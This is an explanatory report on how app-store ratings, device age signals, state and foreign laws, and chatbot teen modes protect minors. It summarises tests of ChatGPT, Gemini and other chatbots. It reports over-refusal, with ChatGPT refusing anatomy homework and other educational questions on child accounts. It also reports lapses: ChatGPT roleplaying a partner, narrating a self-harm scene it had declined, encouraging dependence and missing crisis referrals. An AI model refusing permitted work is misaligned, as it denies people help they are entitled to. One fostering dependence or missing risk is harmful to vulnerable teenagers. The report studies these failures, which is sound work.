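ChatGPT's App Store rating matches its minimum age of 13. In June 2026 the App Store's *ChatGPT* page listed the app as 13+ "with content restrictions", with a note that some content may deserve a higher rating but that the developer manages access to it. The rating therefore depends on OpenAI being able to tell teenagers from adults. A 14-year-old who registered as an adult gets a version of the app that the 13+ rating was not meant to cover.

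Grok's ratings also matched its minimum age in January 2026, when it was rated 13+ on the App Store and T for Teen on Google Play, according to Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026). Ten months later, the App Store's *Grok* page listed sexual content as "infrequent", an answer that leads to a 13+ rating. But Apple's current definitions put romantic or sexual companion characters, which Grok also offers, in the 18+ category. In a review on the same page, one customer calls the companion Ani "super spicy" and warns that she is for adults. A 13+ rating would be defensible only if Grok reliably kept these characters from teenagers, which it can't do by asking for a birth date without checking it.

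Even an accurate rating is easy to misread. Apple's *Design safe and age‑appropriate experiences for your apps and games* describes the rating as the recommended minimum age for downloading an app, which gives some support to the states that accuse OpenAI of using age classifications to suggest safety. Google warns that its ratings describe the maturity of an app's content, not the age group the app was designed for.

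### Audits of the ratings

The most relevant audit, by the research firm Deepsee.io, covered 2,882 AI companion apps on the App Store. PPC Land reports that 1,469 of them, or 51%, were rated 12+ or lower. (Apple's older scale used 12+ where the current one has 13+.) More than a third, 1,058 apps, were rated 4+, including "AI Boyfriend Chat - Husby" and "ChatBot My Virtual Girlfriend".

These counts don't show how many ratings were wrong, because a low rating might be right for a companion that never flirts or discusses sex. It seems unlikely to be right for an app sold as a virtual girlfriend, since romantic exchanges alone should lead to an 18+ rating. Deepsee.io also found that "mental health" was among the most overrepresented phrases in the apps' titles on Google Play and their descriptions on the App Store, so a teenager searching for support may find a companion app instead.

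Some chatbot companies have used the app store's rating as their own age control. The Australian regulator eSafety examined four companion services, Character.AI, Chai, Chub AI and Nomi, and found that none had robust age checks and that they relied on store ratings or self-declaration. Relying on the store rating is circular, because the store based it on the developer's answers. After eSafety's inquiry, Character.AI introduced age assurance in Australia and removed chat for under-18s, while Chub AI withdrew from the country. Chai put its companions behind a subscription, a weaker step if a child can use a parent's payment details.

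Audits of other apps suggest the problem is wider. The child safety group Heat Initiative reviewed about 800 App Store apps in 24 hours and judged that roughly 200 were rated too low, according to Engadget's *Inappropriate apps rated as safe for young children are prevalent*. Those apps had more than 550 million downloads. Nearly all the weight-loss apps it reviewed were rated 4+, but most of the apps for chatting with strangers were rated 17+. The group looked at categories it considered risky, so the one-in-four share can't be used as an estimate for the whole store.

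In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog, found more than 100 "nudify" apps, which make sexual images from ordinary photos, in Apple's and Google's app stores. Each company removed more than two dozen of them after the group and CNBC raised the matter, and the age ratings of some others were raised. IBTimes UK's *'Nudify' Apps Still Appear In Apple, Google Platforms Despite Policy Bans* reports that a later search still found nudify apps, 31 of them rated suitable for minors. Apple then removed 15 apps and Google seven, according to the Tech Transparency Project's *Dangerous by Design*. Both companies evidently act on complaints, but they relied on outsiders to find these apps.

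The clearest conflict between ratings and terms involved apps for kink and hookups. Their own terms excluded anyone under 17, but Apple's ratings presented them as suitable for 11-year-olds, according to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection. This account does not involve chatbots and is second-hand, from the page *Failing The Kids It Claims To Protect* by the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, a campaign group. It does show that a store can give an app a lower age rating than the app's terms set, even when those terms are available to the store.

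### How a device passes an age band to an app

An age signal describes the user, unlike an age rating, which describes the app. A chatbot company that wants to separate users who are under 13, 13 to 17, and 18 or over can have its iPhone app request the user's age range through a tool called Declared Age Range. The phone displays the request, and if the user agrees, the app receives the range but not the birth date. An app can set up to three minimum ages, which creates four ranges, according to PPC Land's *Declared Age Range*.

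The age band comes from the birthday on the Apple Account. For a child in a Family Sharing group, a parent can choose to share the band always, never, or only after the child agrees each time. According to Apple's *Declared Age Range*, the user or a parent declares the age information, and a payment card, government ID or another method may confirm it.

Google's equivalent, Play Age Signals, has default bands of 0–12, 13–15, 16–17 and 18+. It also sends a status that indicates where the age came from. Google's *Use Play Age Signals API (beta)* gives these main statuses:

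| Status | Source of the age |
|---|---|
| Verified | Google checked it, for example with an ID, a credit card or facial age estimation |
| Supervised | A parent set it on a child's managed account |
| Declared | The user or a parent stated it |
| Unknown | Google has no age for the user |
| None | The user does not share an age, or Google does not offer signals there |

In the version Google published in May 2026, a user's age could be declared but not verified in Brazil, and verified or supervised but not declared in the American states covered. A chatbot company should therefore trust "18+" from Texas more than "18+" from Brazil, where a child may have typed the birth date. Apps installed from outside Google Play receive no signal from Google.

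Google started sending age signals in Brazil in March 2026. Feng (2026) announced in *Delivering safer, age-appropriate experiences on Google Play* that Google planned to add Australia and Canada by mid-August and the rest of the world later in the year. Parents control sharing through Family Link, and one setting covers every app that uses the system. Google does not share a child's age range by default, so the system depends on parents turning sharing on wherever the law doesn't require it.

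Neither Apple nor Google requires chatbot apps to do much with the age signal. Feng tells developers that they keep "complete agency" over how they tailor their apps, and Apple makes them solely responsible for complying with the law. Apple requires social media apps to request an age range if they want the label "social media disabled for users under 13", but it has no similar label for chatbots. Google's *Play Age Signals overview* allows developers to use the data only for age-appropriate experiences, not for advertising or profiling.

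A company also has a legal reason not to request the age signal. If the signal places a user under 13, the company will find it hard to deny actual knowledge of the user's age under COPPA. A company that does request the signal must choose a default for users who decline to share it. If the default is the adult version, a teenager can decline and then enter a false birth date as before.

### The app store laws

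Texas, Utah and Louisiana have passed laws that require app stores to verify users' ages, get parents' approval for minors and give developers age information, according to Google Play's *Introducing Play Age Signals API (beta)* (2025). The Texas law has the longest court history of the three.

The Texas App Store Accountability Act, also called SB 2420, requires stores to use a "commercially reasonable" method to verify age. A minor needs a parent's consent to download an app or buy something in it. The law also affects age clauses, because a store may not enforce terms of service against a minor who accepted them without the required consent. It does less about inaccurate ratings, since a developer is not liable for a wrong rating if it applied widely adopted industry standards consistently and in good faith.

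Judge Robert Pitman blocked the Texas App Store Accountability Act in December 2025, shortly before it was due to take effect, because it probably violated the First Amendment. He compared it to requiring bookstores to check every customer's age at the door and get a parent's consent before a minor could enter or buy a book (Fox Rothschild, *Texas Federal Court Enjoins Texas App Store Accountability Act*, 2025).

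The Fifth Circuit let the law take effect on 4 June 2026. Its order in *Students Engaged in Advancing Texas v. Paxton* (2026) treats an app download as a commercial transaction, even when the app is free, because users give their data in exchange. Texas therefore needed to show only a reasonable fit between the law and its aim of protecting children. The judges also thought Pitman had probably gone too far by blocking enforcement for everyone instead of only for the parties who sued.

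The commercial argument is stronger for the parental consent rule than for the age check, because a child who installs a chatbot accepts a contract and hands over data. The law also makes adults prove their age before downloading a news app, and Pitman's bookstore comparison fits that burden better. The appeals court decided only that Texas was likely to win, so the question remains open.

On 6 July the Supreme Court declined to block the Texas law while the lawsuits continue (Totenberg and Martin, 2026, *Supreme Court lets Texas restrict minors' access to app stores*). No later ruling is known to have changed that, so the law appears to be in force as of early December 2026. At first, signals in Texas covered only eligible users who had created their accounts after 28 May, according to the July 2026 version of Google's *Use Play Age Signals API (beta)*, so they would not have covered a 14-year-old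 with an older account and a false birth date.

As passed, the main duties in Utah's law were to begin in May 2026 and those in Louisiana's in July. Yet in late July, Google listed Texas as the only American state where it was sending age signals, and promised updates before laws elsewhere took effect. Congress was considering a federal version when Judge Pitman blocked the Texas law, according to *Judge blocks Texas app store age verification law*, but none is known to have passed.

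California chose a different model in its Digital Age Assurance Act (AB 1043), which was signed in October 2025 and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. When someone sets up a device, the operating system must ask the account holder for the user's age or birth date. Developers must then request the user's age band when the user downloads and opens their app. The law requires no ID or face check, so a false answer at setup would produce a false signal.

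The California law's main strength is that it treats a developer as having actual knowledge of a user's age band once the app receives the signal, even if the developer deliberately ignores it. This applies wherever that person uses the service, so a chatbot company that learned from a girl's phone that she was 12 could not claim ignorance when she logged in on its website. If the company has clear and convincing information that the signal is wrong, it must rely on that information instead. A child's statements in the chat might sometimes meet that standard, though a single "I'm 13" probably would not.

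### The case for one check per device

Setting an age once is easier for parents than setting it in every app. They can do it before the child reaches a sign-up page, and they don't have to send an ID to several chatbot companies. Apple objects to verifying everyone at the app store. As reported in Biometric Update's *Apple volleys age verification question back to sites and apps*, it compares this to a mall asking everyone going to the food court for a birth date, instead of leaving the shop that sells alcohol to check its own customers.

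*An Age Range API Is Coming to iOS Later This Year*, a post on the blog Pixel Envy, makes a good case that Apple could wait to check someone's age until they try to download an app that requires it. One check by Apple would also leave fewer copies of the person's documents than separate checks by several developers. Apple's rule for 18+ apps in Brazil, Singapore and Australia now works much like this.

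The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, has a lighter proposal. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) recommends an optional "trustworthy child flag" that a parent could switch on when setting up a device or later. Apps and websites with age-restricted content would have to check for the flag and block that content for flagged users. Adults would not have to prove their age, and chatbot companies would not have to collect more personal data. Ambrose opposes universal age checks.

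The flag would help most in families where a parent knows about it and wants the restrictions. It would do nothing for a child whose parents never switch it on, and many parents have helped their children get past age limits. The proposal concerns age-restricted content, and unless the law defined that term broadly, a flag might keep a 15-year-old from sexual roleplay without reducing the risk of emotional dependence.

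Any device signal also misses children who use a chatbot in a way that bypasses it. For example, if parents set the right age on 60% of children's phones, and 70% of those children's chatbot use goes through an app that receives the signal, the system covers 42% of use (assuming all the children use chatbots equally). Some of the missed use is on websites. The Texas law covers app stores, so a teenager can avoid its checks by opening a chatbot in a browser. Ambrose's flag would reach websites. California's rule would still apply to a user who logs in to the same account on a website, but not to one who uses the site without logging in.

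Shared devices, which many younger children use for AI, are a harder case because the signal describes the account, not the person holding the phone. When a child borrows a parent's phone, the chatbot receives "18+", possibly marked as verified. The company may then trust that signal more than a typed birth date, which would make the child harder to detect.

The system also depends heavily on Apple and Google. *Supreme Court won't block Texas app-store age check* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes Texas as turning them into the internet's age gate. One wrong birth date could affect every app on a child's phone, whereas a mistake by OpenAI affects only ChatGPT. Google also has a conflict of interest because it runs Gemini and sets the terms on which competing chatbots receive age signals on Android. A chatbot company that relied on the signal alone could not catch a wrong age, so it would still need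 to look for signs that a user is younger than the phone indicates.

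## What changes when a chatbot treats a user as a minor

A correct age signal helps protect a 14-year-old only if the chatbot then treats her differently from an adult. Companies that act on a user's age either give minors a restricted version, as OpenAI and Google do, or take the chatbot away from them. Character.AI decided in 2025 to remove its main feature for minors.

### ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI launched its current teen mode, ChatGPT for Teens, on 18 August 2026. It is a set of extra instructions, filters and interface features, not a separate model. In *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), OpenAI promises stronger safeguards on self-harm, violence, eating disorders, dangerous activities and explicit content. A setting called "Reduce sensitive content" is on by default, and teenagers can't turn it off.

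OpenAI's rules for minors are in the under-18 section of its Model Spec, the company's published description of how its models should behave. With minors, ChatGPT should avoid romantic language, never suggest that it has feelings, and not make them emotionally dependent on it. It should also refuse first-person sexual or violent roleplay, even when the scene is not graphic. The rules are the same for 13- and 17-year-olds, and Common Sense Media could not detect any difference in how ChatGPT treated the two ages.

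Some features work only if a parent links their account to the teenager's. The parent can then set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and receive alerts about conversations that suggest a serious risk. A teenager can bypass the blocked hours by changing the device's time zone.

### The before-and-after test

Common Sense Media was already testing ChatGPT on teenagers' accounts when OpenAI announced the new version, so it repeated the same prompts afterwards. The first test window ran from 13 July to 17 August and the second from 25 August to 28 September. Testers sent more than 4,000 prompts, about half in each window.

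The most serious part of the test used 390 prompts about mental health. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of these warranted a crisis resource. Testers sent the prompts from accounts registered to 13-year-olds and linked to a parent.

| What ChatGPT's reply did (201 prompts) | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the user to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
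| Pointed to a general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| Did at least one of these three things | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged the user to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

ChatGPT therefore missed 26% of the warranted referrals after the launch, compared with 23% before. The difference is about six prompts and could be chance, so the test is stronger evidence that the teen mode failed to fix this problem than that it made it worse. The fall in hotline referrals is less likely to be chance, since the share of replies to depression prompts that named a hotline dropped from 63% to 3%.

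Most of the replies counted as missed referrals must still have encouraged the user to talk to a trusted adult, since 94% of all the replies did. That advice is less useful to someone like "Amara", the 14-year-old test persona, whose father is abusive. ChatGPT also became less likely to check on the user. Before the launch, nearly every reply to these prompts contained a question, often about immediate safety, but afterwards only 13% did.

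The teen mode was better at refusing. ChatGPT refused every request for romantic or sexual roleplay in both windows, and it generally did not give instructions for self-harm or extreme dieting. It was less consistent when the wording was less obvious. When a tester wrote "Are you cheating on me?", ChatGPT answered in the role of a partner. In another chat, it said it would not roleplay someone threatening to harm themselves with a gun, but then narrated the scene.

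Common Sense Media found little change in how ChatGPT responded to emotional dependence. It sent 168 prompts about friendship and everyday teenage life, and most of the answers were much the same before and after the launch. One tester told ChatGPT that her friends thought she talked to it too much. In both periods, the reply included "You don't have to stop talking to me."

Alerts to parents were unreliable. Testers discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts, for up to an hour each, and no parent account received an alert. The broader tests produced four alerts, all on accounts with weeks of conversations about sensitive topics.

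### How far to trust the test

The two testing windows ran one after the other, so the results could reflect a change in the underlying model as well as the new teen mode, as Common Sense Media acknowledges. OpenAI's safety report *GPT-5.6* (2026) says the company began replacing ChatGPT's default models on 6 August, in the middle of the first window. The testers also worked only from the San Francisco Bay Area, left out voice mode and image generation, and did not calculate how often their raters agreed.

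The test also compares two versions for teenagers, because OpenAI was already applying content protections to users who gave an age under 18 before the August launch. It therefore can't show how much safer a teenager is in the teen mode than in the adult version.

Common Sense Media runs the test through its Youth AI Safety Institute, which is partly funded by the industry. Its funders include the OpenAI Foundation, Pinterest and OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. The institute says it has complete editorial independence. In January 2026, Common Sense Media (2026) and OpenAI also announced joint support for a California ballot measure on children's use of AI. The links to OpenAI are unlikely to explain such a harsh verdict, since they would favour a lenient one. Anthropic's funding could raise the suspicion that the test is biased against OpenAI, particularly as Common Sense Media wants ChatGPT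 closed to teenagers for now and Anthropic already bars them from Claude.

OpenAI made three specific objections to the test, according to Fried (2026), in *ChatGPT poses "unacceptable risk" to teens, third-party testing shows*:

- Many of the alert tests took place before the parent and teen accounts had finished linking, which can take several hours. Common Sense Media replies that some of its accounts had been linked for longer than the roughly three hours required.
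- Age prediction can take up to two weeks, and users get some added protections in the meantime, though weaker ones than in ChatGPT for Teens. This could explain why the adult-registered accounts never switched during a seven-day test. It also means that a child who lies about her age may spend two weeks without the full teen mode.
- OpenAI's larger-scale data shows that it displayed hotlines to under-18s more often during the test period. Fried gives no figures for this. Both findings could be true, because real teenagers' conversations differ from a fixed set of test prompts.

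OpenAI has started publishing its own scores for how well its models follow the rules for teenagers. On difficult examples, the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol followed the rules 98.7% of the time on self-harm, 97.1% on sexual content, 86.5% on age-restricted goods and dangerous activities, and 80.8% on eating disorders. OpenAI warns that these examples are not typical of everyday use.

### Gemini's versions for children and teenagers

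Common Sense Media's *Google's Gemini Platforms for Kids and Teens Pose Risks Despite Added Filters* (2025) rated both the under-13 and the teen version of Gemini "High Risk" and described them as the adult product with extra safety features. Both could produce unsuitable material about sex, drugs and alcohol, as well as unsafe mental health advice, and failed to recognise serious symptoms. They did better on emotional dependence because they clearly told children that Gemini was a computer, not a friend.

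To protect privacy, Google's chatbot versions for minors did not remember earlier conversations. This left less personal data in the system but made conflicting advice more likely. If a girl mentions an eating disorder on Monday, a chatbot with no memory may help her plan a diet on Tuesday.

The assessment dates from September 2025, and Google has since replaced the models behind Gemini. It is therefore weak evidence of what a child would see in December 2026.

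### Character.AI's removal of open-ended chat

After several lawsuits over harm to young users, Character.AI announced on 29 October 2025 that it would end "open-ended" chats with its characters for under-18s, as Fortune (2025) reported. Minors could keep their accounts but would lose the feature the service was built around. The phase-out began in the United States on 24 November.

The company replaced it with Stories, a visual format in which the user chooses how the characters and plot develop, according to TechRadar's *Character.ai launches Stories to keep teens engaged*. Stories gives a teenager less room to steer a character towards sex or self-harm than a free conversation does. It should also be harder to treat as a friend, though no published test of either point is known.

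Child safety advocates praised Character.AI's age limit, but Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) described doubts about how the company would verify ages. Character.AI is not known to have published how many minors kept chatting as adults.

Futurism reported that Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. In early December the company said a buyer had won the platform at auction, subject to court approval, and the service would keep running. It also said under-18s' accounts and data would not go to the buyer. A 15-year-old who wants to return would presumably have to open a new account, and could use that chance to claim to be an adult.

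### Tests with the same prompts

The most direct way to measure the effect of a teen mode would be to send the same prompts to an adult account and a teen account on the same chatbot. No known published test has done this. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5.6 Sol broke the adult rules on sexual content in 8.6% of difficult cases and the teen rules in 2.9%, but these scores can't show the teen mode's effect because the two tests used different examples and different rules.

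The closest substitute is *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Clinicians wrote 106 scenarios, which the researchers expanded into 983 versions. A language model played a teenager aged 13 to 17 and talked to 18 chatbots for up to 20 exchanges per conversation. Each chatbot went through the scenarios twice, once with no special instruction and once with an instruction based on OpenAI's under-18 principles. The instruction gave the user's age range and told the chatbot to put safety first, avoid romantic roleplay and discourage dependence. A second model then scored the conversations against 22 safety criteria.

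| Type of failure | Without the teen instruction | With it | Second rate divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|
| All criteria | 43.3% | 24.9% | 0.58 |
| Romantic or sexual boundaries | 26% | 5% | 0.19 |
| Emotional dependence | 54% | 15% | 0.28 |
| Help with substance misuse | 56% | 22% | 0.39 |
| Missing indirect signs of suicide risk | 52% | 52% | 1.00 |

The instruction worked well at preventing the behaviour it prohibited, but it did not help the chatbots detect when a teenager only hinted at suicide. Common Sense Media found a similar pattern in ChatGPT, which reliably refused sexual roleplay but often left out crisis referrals.

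Mock and colleagues examined the reasoning that some chatbots produce before they reply, and found that replies often failed even when the chatbot had noticed a risk. When chatbots mentioned a risk in their reasoning but did not plan everything the situation required, 58% of their replies failed, compared with 66% when they missed the risk and 14% when they made a full plan. The most common reason for leaving out a step was that the teenager had already refused help.

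A chatbot failed a criterion if it failed in even one version of a scenario, so these percentages are not the share of messages that were harmful. The researchers simulated the teenagers and used the versions of the chatbots sold to developers. A consumer teen mode may add filters and special training, so it could do better than an instruction alone.

A teen mode may also depend too much on alarming words in a request. In *Beyond Prompt Heuristics*, Misra, Okite and Mihalcea (2026) told six models that the user was a teenager. Qwen3.5-27B gave no unsuitable answers to 43 questions about sex or drugs, but it gave unsuitable answers to 80% of 75 ordinary requests for films and television series, often by recommending titles rated for adults. When the researchers changed one word to make a request sound worse, such as asking for an "explicit" film, five of the six models gave fewer unsuitable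 answers, mostly because they refused more often.

An adult-rated film is much less harmful than advice on self-harm. The weakness would matter more with a user like "Priya", the 13-year-old test persona who asks about cutting herself and then rephrases the question as one about kitchen knives.

### How detection and the teen mode combine

Let *u* be the share of minors whom the service still treats as adults, and *r* the teen mode's rate of harmful outputs divided by the adult mode's. If all minors use the chatbot in the same way, their exposure is *u* + (1 − *u*)*r* of what it would be if they all had the adult version. The reduction is therefore

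(1 − *u*)(1 − *r*).

These inputs are illustrative:

| Minors treated as adults (*u*) | Relative harm rate in teen mode (*r*) | Reduction in exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 25% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 45% |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 72% |

No consumer chatbot has a reliable published value for either input. The nearest figure for *u* is the 12% that The Wall Street Journal reported for ChatGPT, and the nearest for *r* is the 0.58 from *SAFE-Teen*. Together they give a reduction of about 37%.

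With *r* at 0.58, even perfect age detection would reduce exposure by only about 42%. If the company detected nobody and 27% of teenagers had an adult age on their account, as Ofcom found on social media, the reduction would still be about 31%. On these figures, improving the teen mode could achieve much more than improving detection. This comparison probably understates the value of detection, because teenagers who claim to be adults are more likely to be looking for what the teen mode blocks.

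The overall figure also doesn't show how much the reduction varies by harm. With *u* at 0.1, the *SAFE-Teen* ratios imply a 73% reduction for failures on romantic or sexual boundaries and 65% for emotional dependence. They imply no reduction for missed hints of suicide, even if a company detects every minor.

### When the service only turns minors away

If a service has an age clause but no teen mode, exposure to harm falls only among the minors who obey the clause. Let *a* be the share of minors who obey, and let *m* be their exposure on other services divided by the exposure they would have had on this one. The clause then reduces exposure by *a*(1 − *m*). If one minor in ten obeys and uses no other service, exposure falls by 10%. If those who obey have half as much exposure elsewhere, it falls by 5%. Nobody has measured the share of minors who obey a chatbot's age clause.

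Turning minors away can also increase their exposure to harm. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) counted harmful features, or "red flags", in replies to simulated users in crisis. For adolescents with suicidal thoughts, companion apps averaged 10.6 red flags per trial and general-purpose chatbots 4.2. Suppose a general-purpose chatbot turns these teenagers away, and some take the same conversations to a companion app while the rest stop. Their total exposure to red flags rises if more than about 40% move to the companion app. A teenager who leaves a companion app for a general-purpose chatbot would usually be better off, which is a point in favour of Character.AI's decision.

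How ChatGPT treats minors affects the dispute over whether teenagers should be able to use it at all. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, reports Common Sense Media's argument that OpenAI should limit ChatGPT to adults until its protections work. Yet when the teen mode launched, Torney and Radesky, in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, had supported separate versions for minors in principle. OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) argues that excluding teenagers would leave them less prepared for adult life, and reports that nearly nine in ten teenage users turn to ChatGPT for learning, information, skills or productivity in a given week.

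OpenAI's figure shows that excluding teenagers would have a downside, but not that the teen mode is safe enough. A teenager can use ChatGPT for chemistry homework and to talk about suicide in the same week. Excluding her would protect her from the risks of talking to ChatGPT about suicide only if she didn't have those conversations somewhere more harmful instead.

### Safer defaults for everyone

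A wrong birth date matters only because the adult version is riskier for a minor. If everyone had the teen version, minors' exposure would fall by 1 − *r* whatever age they typed. With *r* at 0.5, it would fall by 50%, compared with 45% on a service that misses one minor in ten and 25% on one that misses half. Safer defaults would therefore help most on services that are bad at detecting minors.

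*Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety* (2026) explains that California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act of 2022 similarly requires businesses to either estimate users' ages or give everyone child-level protection. In Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*, Josh Golin of Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, wants companies to start with the most protective settings and let parents relax them, since most parents never use the controls they are given.

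Common Sense Media wants OpenAI to treat every user as a minor unless it has verified that they are an adult, and to keep known teenagers off ChatGPT until it fixes the problems. Together, these recommendations would also shut out adults who had not verified their age.

Giving everyone the teen version would be less drastic, but it would still affect far more adults than minors. ChatGPT has over a billion weekly users, of whom about 100 million are minors. At the reported 12% error rate, the change would protect about 12 million more minors and restrict about 900 million adults, or 75 adults for each newly protected minor.

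Many of those adults would hardly notice, but a novelist might be unable to work on a violent scene. Stricter settings also block harmless requests. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of OpenAI's Parental Control System*, Ersoz, Afroogh and colleagues (2026) found that ChatGPT often refused educational questions on a child's account, including anatomy homework, historical analysis that quoted slurs and basic advice on avoiding hackers. OpenAI's *Strong Teen Safety Protections* says the adult version has to balance safety with helpfulness and user autonomy, and refusing adults such requests would upset that balance.

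The case for applying one standard to all users is strongest where it would not deprive adults of anything they want. No adult benefits when a chatbot overlooks a hint of suicide, so a company could fix that for everyone without knowing anyone's age. The main drawback would be some unnecessary referrals, like those ChatGPT gave in reply to 27 of 30 ADHD prompts that did not call for one. But some adults want sexual roleplay, so a company that offers it needs to know which users are adults.

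Better models could also make the adult version safer without more refusals. In the *SAFE-Teen* tests, GPT-6.1 Sol failed 14.0% of the criteria without the teen instruction, while all the chatbots failed an average of 24.9% with it. OpenAI reports that its newer GPT-6 Astra handles unsafe requests better than GPT-5.6 Sol while refusing fewer harmless ones. Improvements like these would also help a ten-year-old who uses ChatGPT without an account, whom a teen mode is likely to miss.

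## Laws that require more than a stated age

Under COPPA, a general-audience chatbot company can ask for a birth date and accept the answer, and it has no further duty until it learns that a user is under 13. State legislators want to change that. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts about 126 chatbot bills introduced in 37 states in 2026. New laws in California and New York take effect on 1 January 2027, and several other countries already have rules in force.

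These rules all protect people under 18, but they differ mainly in how much a company has to find out about its users. Some create duties only toward users the company knows are minors. Others require a reasonable effort to establish age, and the strictest require a reliable check. The table lists the rules roughly from the weakest requirement to the strongest.

| Rule | Services covered | Is self-declaration enough? | Maximum penalty | Status in early December 2026 |
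|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | Companion chatbots, broadly defined | Yes, unless the company knows the user is a minor | Private suits for $1,000 per violation, or actual damages if higher | In force; duties toward known minors end on 31 December |
| California, Adam's Law (SB 1119) | The same | Not on a website, but a phone's age signal may rest on one | $5,000 per child for each negligent violation, $15,000 if intentional | Signed; starts 1 January 2027, most duties 1 July |
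| New York, S. 9051-B | Nearly all chatbots | Only if the user claims to be a minor | $25,000 per violation | Signed; starts 1 January 2027 |
| China, draft rules on humanlike AI | Chatbots that imitate human personality | No | Set by other laws | Draft published December 2025 |
| EU, guidelines on minors | Online platforms, including chatbots built into them | No | 6% of worldwide turnover for breaching the underlying act | Published July 2025; not binding |
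| Brazil, digital statute for children | Online services that minors are likely to use | Not for material barred to minors | 10% of Brazilian revenue, up to R$50 million per violation | In force since March 2026 |
| UK, Online Safety Act | Some chatbots, depending on their features | Not for the most harmful material | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher | Child safety duties in force since July 2025 |
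| Australia, industry codes | Companion and other chatbots that can produce restricted material | No | A$49.5 million | In force since March 2026 |
| US, GUARD Act | AI chatbots | No | $100,000 per violation | Proposed |

### Duties toward known minors

California's SB 243, in effect since January 2026, defines a companion chatbot by what the system can do, such as meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. How the company markets the chatbot doesn't matter, so in *Adam's Law* (2026), the lawyers Eichen and Leong expect the definition to cover some general-purpose chatbots too.

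The California Legislature's *Companion Chatbots* requires some protections for every user, including a protocol for people who express suicidal thoughts. If the company knows that a user is a minor, it must also disclose that the chatbot is AI, suggest a break every three hours and take reasonable measures to prevent sexually explicit content. People injured by a violation can sue.

SB 243 has the same weakness as COPPA. It doesn't require companies to check users' ages, so a 14-year-old who claims to be 30 gets none of the extra protections unless the company learns their real age.

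### California's choice between checking and protecting everyone

In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed Adam's Law, which replaced companion chatbot operators' duties toward users they knew were minors. The law requires operators either to determine each user's age or to give every user the protections meant for children (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026).

In an app, the company determines age by requesting the age signal that another California law will require phones to provide. If the signal can't establish the user's age, usually because they are using a web browser, the company must reasonably determine that the user is not a minor. That standard comes from SB 976, the state's 2024 social media law. The attorney general proposed detailed rules for it in May 2026 and planned to finish them by the end of the year.

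Under those proposed rules, a company could not rely on self-declaration, on restrictions in its terms or on a payment method available to minors to establish age. Contractual age limits "are not an effective method of determining a user's age", according to the California Department of Justice's *Initial Statement of Reasons*. The department cites studies showing that millions of children under 13 use services whose terms exclude them. These studies don't show that age clauses deter nobody, but the department's conclusion doesn't depend on that, because even a clause that deterred half of all children would not show how old a particular user is.

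The acceptable methods would include behavioural signals, cryptographic techniques and government ID, according to Jones Day's *California Attorney General Publishes Proposed Regulations Implementing Social Media Addiction Law* (2026). A company could not make ID the only option or treat an inconclusive result as proof of adulthood. It would also have to consider everything else it knew about the user, including information it held for marketing. A chatbot company might then find it hard to accept a borderline face estimate for a user whose conversations over the past week had been about middle school.

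California's law is much more lenient about apps. A chatbot company can't rely on a birth date typed on its website, but it can usually rely on the age band its app receives from a phone, even though that band is based on a birth date typed when the phone was set up. A false date entered during setup can therefore give the app an adult age band.

A company that bars minors must still determine users' ages and publish a description of its method. If Claude counts as a companion chatbot, Anthropic could not rely on its 18+ clause, though it would avoid most of the law's other duties.

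Companies that admit minors must turn off the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations and its push notifications by default. They must also limit each session to one hour and total use to two hours a day. Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings. Companies must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from expressing romantic interest in a child or encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support. These duties address more of the known harms than SB 243 did, but a daily limit gives teenagers another reason to pose as adults.

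Giving everyone the child protections would not avoid age checks altogether. The default limits would stay on until the company had actual knowledge that the user was not a child, so a 40-year-old with no age signal would be limited to two hours a day.

SB 243's duties toward known minors end on 1 January 2027, but most of their replacements start on 1 July. Read literally, Adam's Law requires companies to determine users' ages during those six months but requires them to do little with the result.

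One negligent violation affecting 10,000 children could bring $50 million in penalties. Children who suffer actual harm can sue over missing safeguards, but only public prosecutors can enforce the duty to determine age.

### New York's rule for unsafe features

New York's law covers more chatbots than California's. It applies to generative AI that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses", whether or not it can act as a companion. LaCasse reported the signing in October 2026 in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*.

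The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) lists 12 unsafe features, including claiming to be human, flattering the user, encouraging secrecy and producing sexually explicit material. A company may provide them only if it doesn't know that the user is a minor and has used an approved method to determine that the user is not one. A company that never checked could not defend itself by saying it didn't know the user's age.

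The approved methods come from New York's age rules for social media, which are also due to take effect in the new year, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2026), an American digital rights group. If those rules are not in effect, the chatbot law has its own standard, under which a company can accept a user's claim to be a minor but not a claim to be an adult. This is a sensible use of self-declaration, because few adults have a reason to claim to be minors. The company must also offer more than one method, including one that either avoids government ID or keeps the user anonymous to the company.

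The Business Council of New York State, a business lobby group, objected in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that an earlier version of the bill covered homework tools, coding assistants and other products that don't pose the harms of companion chatbots. The signed version exempts customer service and research tools only if they can't respond on other topics, so it still covers a coding assistant that will also talk about a break-up.

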